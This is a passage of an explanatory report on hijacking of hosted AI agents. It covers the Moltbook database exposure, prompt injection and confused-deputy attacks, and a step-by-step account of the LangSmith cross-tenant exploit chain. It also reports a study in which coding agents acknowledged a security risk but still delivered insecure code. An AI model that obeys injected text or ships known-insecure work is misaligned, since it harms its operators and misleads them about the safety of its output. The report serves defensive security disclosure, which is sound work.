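# Unsecured agent-hosting platforms: how hosted AI agents are hijacked by other users, and who answers for it

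## What an agent-hosting platform is and what it must keep apart

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and software tools carry it out. For example, given an email, the model drafts a reply and a mail tool sends it. An agent-hosting platform is an online service where many people run such agents. The provider is the company or person that runs the service. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and on whose behalf it acts. A tenant is a customer whose agents and data share the provider's infrastructure with those of other customers. A tenant may be one person with one agent or a company whose staff operate hundreds.

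Web hosts have kept strangers' sites apart on shared machines since the 1990s, and much of an agent platform's job is the same. Agents make the job harder because each one may hold credentials for its operator's mail, files or money, and each takes direction from ordinary text, which anyone can write. An agent is hijacked when someone other than its operator speaks as it, steers it or uses its access. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers documented a series of such hijackings and of flaws that would have allowed them.

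### The parts of a hosted agent

An agent on the platform is a set of separate records and programs, though it looks like one thing to the person chatting with it. An intruder may get hold of one record or program without the rest.

| Part | What it is | What an intruder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The agent's name, profile and history on the platform | Trade on the trust that readers place in the name |
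| Agent key | The secret that the platform issues so that the agent can prove which account it is | Post, vote and send messages as the agent |
| Instructions | The standing text that sets the model's task and limits | Change what the agent does on every later run |
| Memory | Conversation history, notes and files that last from one run to the next | Read private matter, or plant a falsehood for later |
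| Running process | The program at work on some machine, with its files and network connection | Run commands and read whatever the process can read |
| Schedule | The timer or trigger that starts the agent with nobody present | Make the agent act at a chosen moment, repeatedly |
| Outside-service credentials | Keys or tokens for services such as Gmail or Slack | Read mail, send messages or spend money elsewhere |

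In *Agyn*, a paper on their company's open-source hosting platform, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe how these parts work together. Nothing runs while the agent is idle. When a message arrives in a conversation, a supervising program identifies which agent the conversation needs, fetches that agent's secrets, requests a network identity for it and starts a container, a walled-off set of processes with its own file system. The container attaches the agent's stored disk and receives the earlier conversation, so the agent can continue where it left off. It signals every ten seconds that it is still busy. After five idle minutes, by default, the supervisor stops the container and deletes the network identity but keeps the disk and conversation history.

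In such a design, an agent runs for a few minutes at a time and otherwise exists only as stored records. Anyone who can alter those records controls the agent's next run without breaking into a running machine, so a poorly secured database can be as dangerous as a poorly secured server.

The parts also come from different parties. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) list the cloud company supplying the machines, the model's developer, the developer who wrote the agent's prompts, the makers of its outside tools, and the users who give the agent confidential material. Any of them can introduce a fault that an observer would blame on "the agent".

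### Who runs the process

Some platforms hold only the agent's account. The best-known is Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and human visitors are meant only to read. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. Moltbook stores each agent's name, posts, private messages and agent key. The agent's process, instructions and credentials for outside services are normally elsewhere, most often in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people install on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through a messaging app. Moltbook's database was open to any visitor in January 2026. Anyone who copied it could post as the agents, but would not normally get their operators' Gmail tokens, because Moltbook doesn't store them.

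Other platforms run the agent as well. No-code agent builders let a customer assemble one from menus and forms. Cloud runtimes supply the machines, storage and scaling for an agent that a developer has written. Bodea and colleagues name Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Databricks and Amazon among the companies that sell such runtimes, and Benkovich and Valkov add Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. Consumer agents need no assembly. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, gives each person a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one) with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), that machine also holds the person's data and the credentials for every service they connect.

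OpenAI's rival product, Dots, is part of ChatGPT. OpenAI has extended it from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user opens to it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager and that OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address. The address would make it easy to forward things to the agent, but it may also give strangers another way to send it text, unless OpenAI restricts who can write.

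On this second kind of platform, the provider holds nearly everything in the table, so a single fault can expose far more than a name.

The available user numbers count different things. Moltbook's own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June 2026, of which human owners had verified 206,839, about 7 per cent. Because a script can open accounts on the site, registrations are a poor measure of how many people are involved. For Muse, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. Fewer used it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal Meta data behind The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.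 Roughly a million people were therefore using Muse without prompting it every week, as one would expect with a product that does things without being asked.

The nearest figure for Dots is a rough one: OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). Dots can draw most of its users from these subscribers, but the figure doesn't show how many have set up an agent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists the feature as on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, so some employees will have an agent without having looked for one.

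### Three boundaries

A platform has to keep customers apart. If two opposing law firms rent agents from the same provider, neither firm's agent should be able to open the other's files, however badly either firm has set things up. Meta gives each person a separate machine and describes this as a boundary that no one else's agent can cross.

The platform also has to keep a single customer's agents apart from each other. A company may run one agent that answers enquiries from the public and another that handles payroll, both in the same cloud account. Because the enquiries agent reads whatever the public sends, someone will eventually talk it into misbehaving, so it should not be able to reach payroll.

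The last boundary separates users of the same agent. A support agent that serves Ann in one conversation and Ben in the next uses the same instructions and credentials for both, but it must not give Ann the details of Ben's order. Benkovich and Valkov tie each running copy of an agent to one user and one task, and allow only a conversation's participants to access it.

In many published cases, the attack crosses only the boundary between one customer's agents. In cloud runtimes, this often happens because an agent's execution role, the set of cloud permissions attached to it while it runs, is broad enough to cover other agents in the same account. Such a flaw can be ruinous for that customer without affecting any others. The customer can usually fix it by narrowing the role, whereas only the provider can fix a flaw in the isolation between customers. A report that an attacker could "take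 over other agents" may therefore refer only to agents belonging to the same customer.

OpenClaw is a useful test case because its developers have documented which of these boundaries the software is meant to enforce. Its central process, the Gateway, receives messages, checks who sent them and routes them to agents. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that each Gateway should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and that users who might attack each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate machines.

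By default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment for risky code) can list, read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the Gateway, including other users' transcripts. A sandboxed agent can reach only the sessions it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still see its transcripts. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Administrators can tighten the settings between agents, and the developers recommend doing so when agents have different levels of trust. However, the developers close reports that treat the defaults as a vulnerability.

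OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* prescribes a separate, complete installation, called a cell, for each customer, or tenant. Each cell has its own Gateway, container, stored state, credentials, workspace, messaging accounts and access token, and sits on its own internal network so that cells cannot address one another directly. The tool that manages cells is still experimental. The developers advise stronger isolation between containers, or small virtual machines, for riskier tenants, and separate machines under separate administration for openly hostile ones.

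This position is defensible, and more candid than that of many products, but it leaves a lot to the people who deploy the software. Tencent and Z.ai are among the companies that have announced services built on OpenClaw. Any such service has to isolate its customers from one another itself, because a shared Gateway does not. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, added sessions that several people can share, which makes it easier to forget that users must trust one another.

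### The attacker

In this report, the attacker is an ordinary user or visitor. The attacker can open a free account, set up an agent, write posts, send messages or email to other people's agents, read the code a website sends to every browser, and alter the requests the browser sends back. The attacker has no password to the provider's servers and no accomplice on its staff.

Bodea and colleagues assume a far stronger adversary, one who controls the cloud, including the host machine's operating system and the software that divides it into virtual machines. Their defense uses processors and graphics chips that shield memory from the machine's owner. Meta plans a related protection for Muse, whose machines are private to each user but run on Meta's infrastructure, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The company has promised a version encrypted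 with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta could not look inside.

Encrypting data so that the provider can't read it addresses a real privacy concern. It doesn't protect a database with no access rules or stop an agent from obeying a stranger's email, because in those cases the platform works as built and the attacker uses ordinary access. Under OpenClaw's hosting guide, too, tenants need protection from each other but must all trust the host, and the design doesn't aim to resist a compromised host. Assuming a weak attacker also makes responsibility harder to avoid, because if a visitor with a browser could carry out the attack, neither the provider nor the operator can blame it on a hostile government.

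### How a platform tells who may do what

Authentication means checking who is making a request. For example, when a post arrives with an agent key, the forum checks which account that key belongs to. Authorisation means deciding what that party may do. After a mail service has recognised Ann, it still has to check that she may open the mailbox she is requesting.

Platforms often get the first right and forget the second, or mistake something else for either. OpenClaw's developers, for example, warn against treating its session keys as credentials. A session key labels each conversation and selects where a message goes, but it doesn't prove that the sender is allowed in. Benkovich and Valkov's design separates the checks. A certificate, a kind of digital identity card, establishes which agent is calling before any application code runs. One set of rules then limits which services the agent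 can reach, and another gives each party a role as owner, maintainer or participant, which determines who may configure the agent and who may only talk to it.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, without further proof. Someone who finds an agent's token in a log file can use it from any computer. Bearer tokens are widely used because they are simple, but the service receiving one cannot distinguish a stolen copy from the original.

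Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, an agent comparing room prices might open a hotel's web page, find a line telling AI assistants to forward their user's latest emails, and forward them. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both the operator's request and the hotel's page as text. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, an older product than Dots, OpenAI lists prompt injection among the risks of signing the agent in to websites and says its safeguards remove some but not all of these risks.

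A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a guest in a company's group chat asks the company's agent for a salary list that the agent can open but the guest cannot, and the agent posts it. Prompt injection can cause this, but a plain request may be enough. OpenClaw's developers describe most failures of their software as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

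A confused deputy is hard to catch because its request can pass every check made by the system that receives it. The file server receives a valid credential belonging to the right agent, and the agent is allowed to open the file it requests. Authentication and authorisation both succeed, yet the salaries go to the wrong person. Only a check on which user the agent was acting for could have blocked the request.

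### Three grades of hijacking

The mildest form of hijacking is posting under the agent's name. An intruder who has the agent key, or has found a way to post without it, publishes or sends messages that readers take for the agent's own. Meanwhile, the real agent may be running undisturbed on its operator's computer. The false messages harm the operator's reputation and anyone who believes them.

The next grade is steering, in which the intruder changes what the agent does by rewriting its instructions, planting text in its memory or feeding it text that it obeys. The intruder can then use the agent's abilities, and can keep using them for as long as the planted text survives, even after the operator has changed every password.

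Intrusion is most serious when the intruder uses the agent's access to other services to read the operator's mail, copy files or spend money. The harm then occurs outside the platform, and much of the evidence is in the logs of those services, such as Gmail or a bank.

An attacker does not have to go through these grades in order. Someone who copies a Gmail token from a provider's storage can read the mail without the model ever running. If an agent has no tools or connected accounts, someone who steers it can change only what it says. The grade depends on which part of the agent the flaw exposed and what the operator had connected to it, so two customers hit by the same flaw can suffer very different losses.

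### Why a stolen agent is worse than a stolen forum account

Someone who steals an ordinary forum account gets a name and an archive of old messages but has to write any new posts themselves, whereas an agent keeps acting on its own. Schlicht has said that agents return to Moltbook about every half hour. Muse continues long tasks after its user closes the app, and OpenAI advertises Dots as looking for ways to help before anyone asks. Because these products are designed to work this way, the operator is usually not watching when something changes.

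An agent may also need standing access to a user's accounts. A person who logs in to a shop to buy a lamp logs out afterwards, but an agent that watches for price drops needs to see receipts and shop pages all month. The sums involved are no longer trivial. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that, according to Zuckerberg, demand for Muse was so high that he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

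Providers say their agents ask users for approval before taking certain actions. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate program called Sentinel reviews each action that would reach the internet, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. These measures should stop a good deal of crude theft if they work as described by the companies that sell them. But an approval screen helps only if the request looks wrong to a busy user, and it protects better against unwanted messages and purchases than against unauthorized reading of data. By default, a single-operator OpenClaw installation lets the agent run commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which its developers call a deliberate choice for convenience.

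The most important difference between a shared agent platform and an ordinary forum is that agents may act on what strangers write. A forum member who sees a suspicious post from a hijacked account can ignore it, but an agent may follow it and then post something for other agents to read. Someone who hijacks one account can therefore also reach agents on machines they never broke into.

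## How a missing database rule exposed every agent on Moltbook

At the end of January 2026, anyone with a web browser could take over any account on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Moltbook's database lacked rules restricting who could read each record, so it returned every agent's key to anyone who requested it.

### How a browser reaches a database

On a traditional website, the browser reaches the database only through a program on the company's server, which alone holds the database password and decides what each visitor may see. Moltbook runs on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases and gives each one a web address. A site built this way can do without the server program. Code in the web page requests specific records from a named table, and the records come straight back to the browser.

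Every such request carries a publishable key, which identifies the site's database. The browser needs this key to send requests, so the key has to be in the page's code, where any visitor can find it. Visitors can also rewrite the request to name a different table or drop a condition. According to Supabase's *Securing your data*, the publishable key is therefore not a secret, and exposing it is safe only with row-level security on. Supabase also has secret keys, which bypass row-level security and must stay on a server. The key in Moltbook's page was publishable.

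Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide who may read or change each row of a table. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that PostgreSQL checks each request twice. It first checks grants, which determine whether a class of user, such as visitors who haven't signed in, may read or change the table at all. It then applies the row-level rules, which determine which rows the request covers. Each rule works like a condition added to every query. If Ann has signed in and asks for all agents, the database looks only for agents she owns. Without row-level security, no condition is added, and anyone with a grant gets the whole table.

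### Three agents in a table

Take an invented forum whose database contains this table. Karma is the score that readers' votes give an agent.

| Name | Owner | Karma | Agent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Ann | 120 | (Aster's key) |
| Birch | Ben | 45 | (Birch's key) |
| Cedar | Carla | 9 | (Cedar's key) |

A signed-out visitor copies the publishable key from the page and sends two requests, one to list every agent and one to rename Birch. In this example, signed-out visitors have grants for both operations, as they did by default on Supabase at the time.

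| Rules on the table | Result of listing every agent | Result of renaming Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | All three rows, keys included | Birch has a new name |
| Row-level security on, no rules written | No rows | Nothing changes |
| A read rule: owners may see their own row | No rows | Nothing changes |
| Separate rules: anyone may read, owners may change their own row | All three rows, keys included | Nothing changes |

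With the owners' read rule, Ann gets Aster's row once she signs in, and the stranger gets an empty list. Nobody can rename an agent, not even Ben, because row-level security blocks any action that no rule allows. Owners need a separate rule for changes, which should check the row before the change, so that Ben can edit only his own, and the row after it, so that he can't transfer Birch to Carla.

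A forum has to show names and karma to everyone, so its developer may well write a rule that lets anyone read the table. That rule would also expose the agent keys, because row-level security selects rows and each row includes a key. To prevent this, the developer has to move the keys to another table or restrict that column with a separate PostgreSQL setting. A safer design is to store only a one-way fingerprint of each key and compare fingerprints when an agent connects, so that a copied table couldn't be used to log in.

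A blocked change also produces no error message. The database reports that it changed zero rows, which is easy to mistake for success. Supabase therefore tells developers to check afterwards that the target row is intact, and to test their rules as a signed-out visitor and as the wrong user before relying on them.

### What Wiz found

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors. Within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, they had found the publishable key in the page's code and used it to request records from the table of agents. The response included the keys of the site's best-known agents. Wrong guesses at other table names produced error messages that hinted at the right ones, and a second query interface revealed more. Wiz put the total exposed at about 4.75 million records.

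Each agent's record held its agent key, a claim token that a person uses to take ownership of the agent, and a verification code from its registration. The records contained about 1.5 million agent keys in total. Other tables held details of about 17,000 owners and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

Another table held 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a planned developer product. These sign-ups probably explain why reports disagree about how many email addresses leaked. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) gives more than 6,000 owners' addresses, while Wiz gives 35,000 in all. The two figures are consistent if Wiz counted the sign-ups as well as about 6,000 owners' addresses.

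Wiz's log of the disclosure gives the order of events in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer through X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the open table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that it can still change any post |
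| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks those changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz discovers three more open tables, including the one with the sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures them |

Moltbook finished the last fix less than three hours after the report, which is fast for a tiny team on a Saturday night. But it secured tables one at a time, so each round of fixes protected only the tables someone had thought of.

The posts table was easy to miss in a search for leaking private data, because anyone is supposed to be able to read posts. But anyone could also rewrite them. Wiz proved this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a disclosure notice. Moltbook's fix then prevented Wiz from restoring the original, and Moltbook deleted the post a few hours later.

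Even with the table secured, anyone who had already saved an agent's key could keep using it until Moltbook issued a new one.

### The separate discovery

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found the open database independently, and Wiz credits him. He had already contacted Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, about a different flaw. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI." O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI to follow, heard nothing more for a day, and found the database in that time.

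404 Media's reporters checked the finding themselves. They located the database address in Moltbook's code, saw the list of agent keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the flaw to update his Moltbook account. Their test showed, independently of any security company, that someone could start from the public page and alter an account.

O'Reilly thought that Moltbook had either never turned on row-level security for the agents table or had failed to write any rules. The second explanation doesn't fit what he saw, because with row-level security on and no rules written, his request would have returned nothing. Either row-level security was off, or a rule was so loose that it let everyone in.

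He also said two database commands would have protected the keys. That may be true of the agents table, but Wiz's log lists ten other tables, including posts, that needed attention. A better safeguard is a setting that turns on row-level security automatically for every new table, and Supabase already offered one.

### Why the counts of agents differ

The figure of 1.5 million agents counts registrations, and Moltbook did not limit how quickly one person could register agents. Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's work on the site, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million in minutes. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that he had his own agent do it.

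Dividing 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners gives the much-quoted average of 88 agents each. Wiz's report doesn't make clear whether the million accounts from Nagli's test were already in the database when Wiz counted. If they were, they made up two-thirds of the total, and the average for everyone else was about 29.

The site's own counter kept rising. According to Huamani, it showed more than 1.6 million on 5 February. A picture of the homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million.

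Researchers found that far fewer agents had posted or commented than had registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909, about 12 per cent of the registrations at the time. By the end of its observation period, only a few tens of new agents a day were starting to write. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 in data up to 29 March that covered about 93 per cent of the posts and 79 per cent of the comments.

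An intruder could have taken control of 1.5 million accounts, but fewer than 200,000 of them had a history of posts that a reader might trust. About 17,000 people were directly affected as owners. Moltbook had no way to check whether an account had an AI behind it, so these figures don't show how many did.

### Whose keys they were, and what they opened

The "1.5 million API keys" belonged to Moltbook, carried the site's own prefix and worked only there. Some readers took them to be keys for OpenAI or other model companies, but an API key is any secret that lets one program use another. Wiz also found OpenAI keys, in readable text, in private messages that agents had sent one another. It says "some" conversations contained such credentials and gives no count.

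A Moltbook agent key allowed only the mildest form of hijacking, posting under the agent's name. It gave no access to the owner's computer, where the agent itself usually ran. O'Reilly's statement that an intruder could "take full control" of any agent encourages the mistaken belief that it did, as does 404 Media's headline.

Adding to the confusion, O'Reilly also found that many people had set up OpenClaw with its control panel open to the internet. Those panels did contain keys and tokens for outside services, along with full conversation histories, as Okta's *Agents run amok* describes. Someone who found an open panel could do much more than someone with a Moltbook key. But that flaw lay in how individual owners had installed OpenClaw, so securing Moltbook's database did not fix it.

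An intruder could still reach an owner's machine indirectly, by altering a forum post that the owner's agent might obey.

### What "AI wrote the code" explains

On 30 January, the day before Wiz made contact, Schlicht posted on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for Moltbook. He had described the technical design and an AI had built it, a practice known as vibe coding. Commentators quickly blamed the leak on this.

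A missing row-level rule is easy to overlook because it breaks nothing the builder can see. Pages load, agents post, and the site may even seem to work better without rules because no request comes back empty. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 publicly deployed applications in which AI had written at least 90 per cent of the code. Of the 1,186 flaws they confirmed, 55.5 per cent broke a security requirement that the user's request had left unstated. A request for a forum where agents can post, for example, does not state that strangers must not be able to read the keys.

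In the same study, Deng and colleagues tested whether the flaws were inevitable. For each of 70 flaws, they restored the project to its state before the mistake and had AI agents repeat the task three times under each of eight sets of conditions. With a short, non-expert prompt, the flaw came back in 25.7 per cent of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0 per cent. A stronger model made little difference (26.2 per cent), and detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7 per cent, apparently because the agents followed them too literally.

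Across all the conditions, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of those, the coding agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. A founder who reads none of the code will probably miss a warning inside it. The study doesn't show whether Moltbook's AI gave one, but the flaw alone doesn't mean the AI was unaware of the risk.

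Supabase's default settings, rather than AI authorship, explain why an unprotected table was open to the internet. They granted signed-out visitors permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the database's main section. Supabase (2026) announced in April that new tables there would need an explicit grant. It said the old arrangement had assumed a human reviewed each change, whereas AI agents and scripts now create tables without anyone checking. The new default began rolling out to new projects on 30 May, and Supabase set 30 October for existing ones. It applies only to tables created afterwards, so an older project with Moltbook's flaw stays exposed until someone fixes it.

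It also doesn't explain why nobody acted on the available warnings. Three weeks before Moltbook opened, Supabase (2026) described the protections it had added over the previous year. Row-level security was on by default for tables created through its dashboard, but not for tables created by code, which is how AI tools usually create them. Supabase also emailed project owners about any table without it. If those emails worked as described, Moltbook's account should have received at least one. Even without understanding the database, Schlicht could have forwarded a warning to someone who did, or paid for an hour of an expert's time before opening the site to the public.

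People who write their own code make this mistake too. O'Reilly, who supports vibe coding, told 404 Media that faulty access checks have existed as long as the web and that experienced developers overlook them. The difference at Moltbook was speed. The site went from an idea to more than a million registrations before anyone tested its database as an outsider would.

### How often AI-built applications lack the rule

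The most direct measurement comes from Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software. In March 2025, he and a colleague tested sites made with Lovable, a Replit competitor. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that their script visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded each page's requests to outside services and altered them to try to retrieve everything. It found inadequate row-level security in 170 projects, or 10.3 per cent. The exposed material included names, phone numbers, payment details and developers' keys.

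Palmer had a commercial interest in the result, and a few of his published examples are functions that hand out tokens, which row-level rules don't directly control. But the script checked only homepages and never signed in, so it would have missed anything behind a login. Lovable disputes the finding on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the application's data, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*. That argument is about who is to blame and doesn't show that the 10.3 per cent figure is wrong.

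Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was correct. The invented forum would pass such a check even though its "anyone may read" rule exposes all three keys.

*We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (Symbiotic Security, 2026) makes a larger claim. The company sells security services, and its 98 per cent figure is close to meaningless here because it includes sites that merely lack certain recommended browser headers. The scan also lists a visible Supabase public key as a high-severity flaw. The useful figure is that 39 sites, or 3.6 per cent, had tables that anyone could read. The scanner found a public key on only 308 of the sites. If it could test only those, the rate among them was about 13 per cent, close to Palmer's.

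Symbiotic also reports that strangers could change or delete records on 172 sites, or 16 per cent, which is probably too high. The company says its scanner modified no data, so it can't have confirmed the result by changing a record, and a blocked change on Supabase can look like a successful one. Changing a protected row on Supabase also normally requires permission to read it, so a site open to changes should usually be open to reading too. Yet the scan found more than four times as many sites open to changes as sites open to reading.

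Deng and colleagues report a much higher rate, but for a wider category. They found broken access control, meaning any missing or faulty check on who may do what, in 64 per cent of their 200 applications. This category would include a missing database rule, but they don't count that separately.

About one in ten AI-built Supabase sites therefore seems to leave a table open to strangers, though the estimate rests on two scans by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Moltbook's flaw was common but not the norm. None of the three studies ran the same tests on comparable human-written sites, so they can't show how much AI has added to the problem.

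### Whether anything important was at stake

Moltbook was a few days old and arguably held little of value. Most accounts had never written a post. A human could already pose as an agent by sending the site an ordinary web request, so false posts were nothing new. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had initially praised the site, soon called it a "dumpster fire". Even the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, which warns that such sites could become tools for fraud and manipulation, allows that this one may be "a seemingly low-stakes curiosity today".

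That view is about right for most of the 4.75 million records, since a stolen vote or an idle account is worth almost nothing. But some accounts were worth more because of who owned them. O'Reilly pointed out that an intruder with the key to Karpathy's agent could have published a cryptocurrency scam that appeared to come from Karpathy, who had 1.9 million followers on X.

The private messages are harder to dismiss because some contained OpenAI keys. Anyone who holds such a key can run up charges on the owner's account until the owner cancels it at OpenAI, even after Moltbook has secured its tables. The owner may not know that an agent shared the key. There were only 4,060 conversations, so the number of such keys may have been small, but the loss to any one owner didn't depend on how seriously people took the forum.

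Write access was the greater danger. Until 00:44 on 1 February, an intruder could replace the text of the most popular post on the site without an agent key. Thousands of agents read the site's posts, and some of them ran on machines with their owners' mail and files. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reports that anyone used the flaw maliciously. However, O'Reilly and Wiz each found it within days of the launch by looking at code the site sent to every visitor, and others could have done the same. Wiz concluded that the exposure puts the integrity of every post, vote and karma score from that period in question.

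## How the platform decides on whose behalf an agent runs

Each time an agent starts, the platform running it has to decide whose mail, calendar and files it may open. Moltbook did not face this decision because it did not run agents. Often the person concerned is not logged in when the agent starts, as with an agent that posts a plan for the day at eight in the morning, so the platform has to rely on its earlier record of whose agent it is. Four flaws that became public in 2026 let outsiders influence the decision or bypass it.

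### One run, from request to tool call

LangSmith Agent Builder, which LangChain has since renamed LangSmith Fleet, lets people build agents without writing code. Suppose Ann uses it to build an agent for her morning plan. She writes the instructions, picks tools for reading Google Calendar and posting to Slack, connects both accounts and sets a timer.

The result is a database record. The security researcher 0xn3va explains in *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* that customers' agents all run on the same general-purpose code, and that a record of instructions and settings turns this code into a particular agent. The record also holds Ann's user ID and her tenant's ID. The service compares these IDs with those of the person asking before letting anyone read or edit the agent.

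When Ann sends her agent a message, the run goes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Source of Ann's identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Ann's browser sends her message and names the agent | Her login, sent with the request |
| 2. Authentication | The server checks the login and looks up her user and tenant IDs | The verified login |
| 3. Storage | The server writes the run to a database, with the message, the settings, Ann's IDs and a temporary key in her name | Passes from the login into stored data |
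| 4. Pickup | A background program, the worker, reads the run and sets Ann as the current user | The stored run |
| 5. Loading | The worker fetches the agent's instructions and list of tools | The stored run, compared with the owner IDs stored on the agent |
| 6. Tool call | A tool server checks the temporary key and gets access to Ann's calendar or Slack | The temporary key |

The service had already stored Ann's identity twice before this run. When she created the agent, the service stored her IDs with it to mark her as its owner. When she connected Slack, the service saved the connection under her user account, and it can use that connection to get new Slack tokens until she removes the connection.

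From step 4 on, the worker reads the current user from the stored run. If someone can alter that entry between Ann's login and the worker's start, the worker will act for the wrong person without any sign of trouble.

### Four weaknesses in LangSmith

An attacker who has an ordinary account on the service and knows Ann's user and tenant IDs could most simply try requesting a run with her IDs in the field for the current user. 0xn3va found that this failed because the server overwrote that field with the logged-in user's details. Bypassing this protection took four weaknesses, none of which would have given access to Ann's accounts on its own.

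The server did not check incoming requests against a list of permitted fields, so it saved any extra fields in the run's settings, next to the ones it used. The attacker could therefore store text there, even though the worker ignores fields it has no use for.

Just before saving the settings, the server also deleted any null characters, which are invisible characters with a special meaning to many programs. It did this because PostgreSQL, the database Moltbook also used, rejects this type of record if it contains one. 0xn3va sent an extra block of settings with the same name as the protected block, plus a null character at the end. The server treated the two blocks as different when it filled in the current user. Deleting the null character then gave both blocks the same name, and PostgreSQL keeps only the last of any duplicates. In this simplified version, an asterisk stands for the null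 character.

| Stage | What the run contains |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends the request | settings\*: user is Ann |
| The server adds the verified user | settings: user is the attacker; settings\*: user is Ann |
| The server deletes null characters | settings: user is the attacker; settings: user is Ann |
| PostgreSQL keeps the last duplicate | settings: user is Ann |

0xn3va's first test produced an error about a missing field that the server always supplies, which meant the smuggled block had replaced the server's own. The trick needed both weaknesses, because the server would have refused the odd name if it had used a list of permitted fields, and PostgreSQL would have refused the record without the cleaning.

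The worker now set Ann as the current user but still couldn't open her Slack, because the tool server required a service key (the temporary key in the table of steps) and the attacker had none in Ann's name. A service key is a signed token that states whom it is for and when it expires, and its signature proves that the service issued it. The key lasts about five minutes, so the code that calls tools replaces any key that is close to expiring. This code read the expiry time without verifying the signature, so the attacker could trigger a replacement with a made-up key that had a past expiry date. The code then issued a genuine key to the current user, which the altered run had set to Ann. On an unaltered run, the same trick would only have renewed the attacker's own key.

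Other parts of the service verified keys and would have rejected the fake one, so 0xn3va had to get it to the renewal code without passing through them. Customers can add their own tool servers and choose which credentials to send them. 0xn3va used this feature to add the service's standard tool server as if it were a private one, with the fake key attached. The agent started under the attacker's own valid login but called tools as Ann.

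It still failed. The agent reported that the tool it needed did not exist. Its list of tools was in its stored files, and the ownership check blocked the worker's request for those files because the worker made it as Ann, while the agent belonged to the attacker.

0xn3va solved this by giving the agent to the victim. The service let only an owner edit an agent, but the owner could set new owner IDs in the edit. 0xn3va delayed the run by ten seconds, transferred the agent and its conversation during the delay, and received messages from a test victim's Slack account. An attacker who had only this last weakness to exploit could have given away an agent but could not have read any of Ann's data.

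The full chain gave the attacker access to every service Ann had connected, because connections belonged to her user account and any agent running as her could use them. (Whether to connect services per user or per agent is a separate design choice.) Ann didn't have to click anything or be online. This was the most serious grade of hijacking, and it crossed the boundary between customers.

The attacker needed her two IDs, which made the attack harder, but this was weak protection. Such IDs are usually too long to guess, but software often shows them in web addresses and logs because they aren't meant to be secret.

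0xn3va reported the flaw on 6 February 2026, and LangChain fixed it within hours. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The records could have misled an investigator looking for misuse, since the stored run named Ann as the user and the agent was by then registered to her. The login on the original request would have been a better clue to who sent it.

### An email address as proof of identity

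At LangSmith, the attacker had to corrupt a record that began with a proper login. ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use for IT requests and other internal business, accepted a user's identity without a login.

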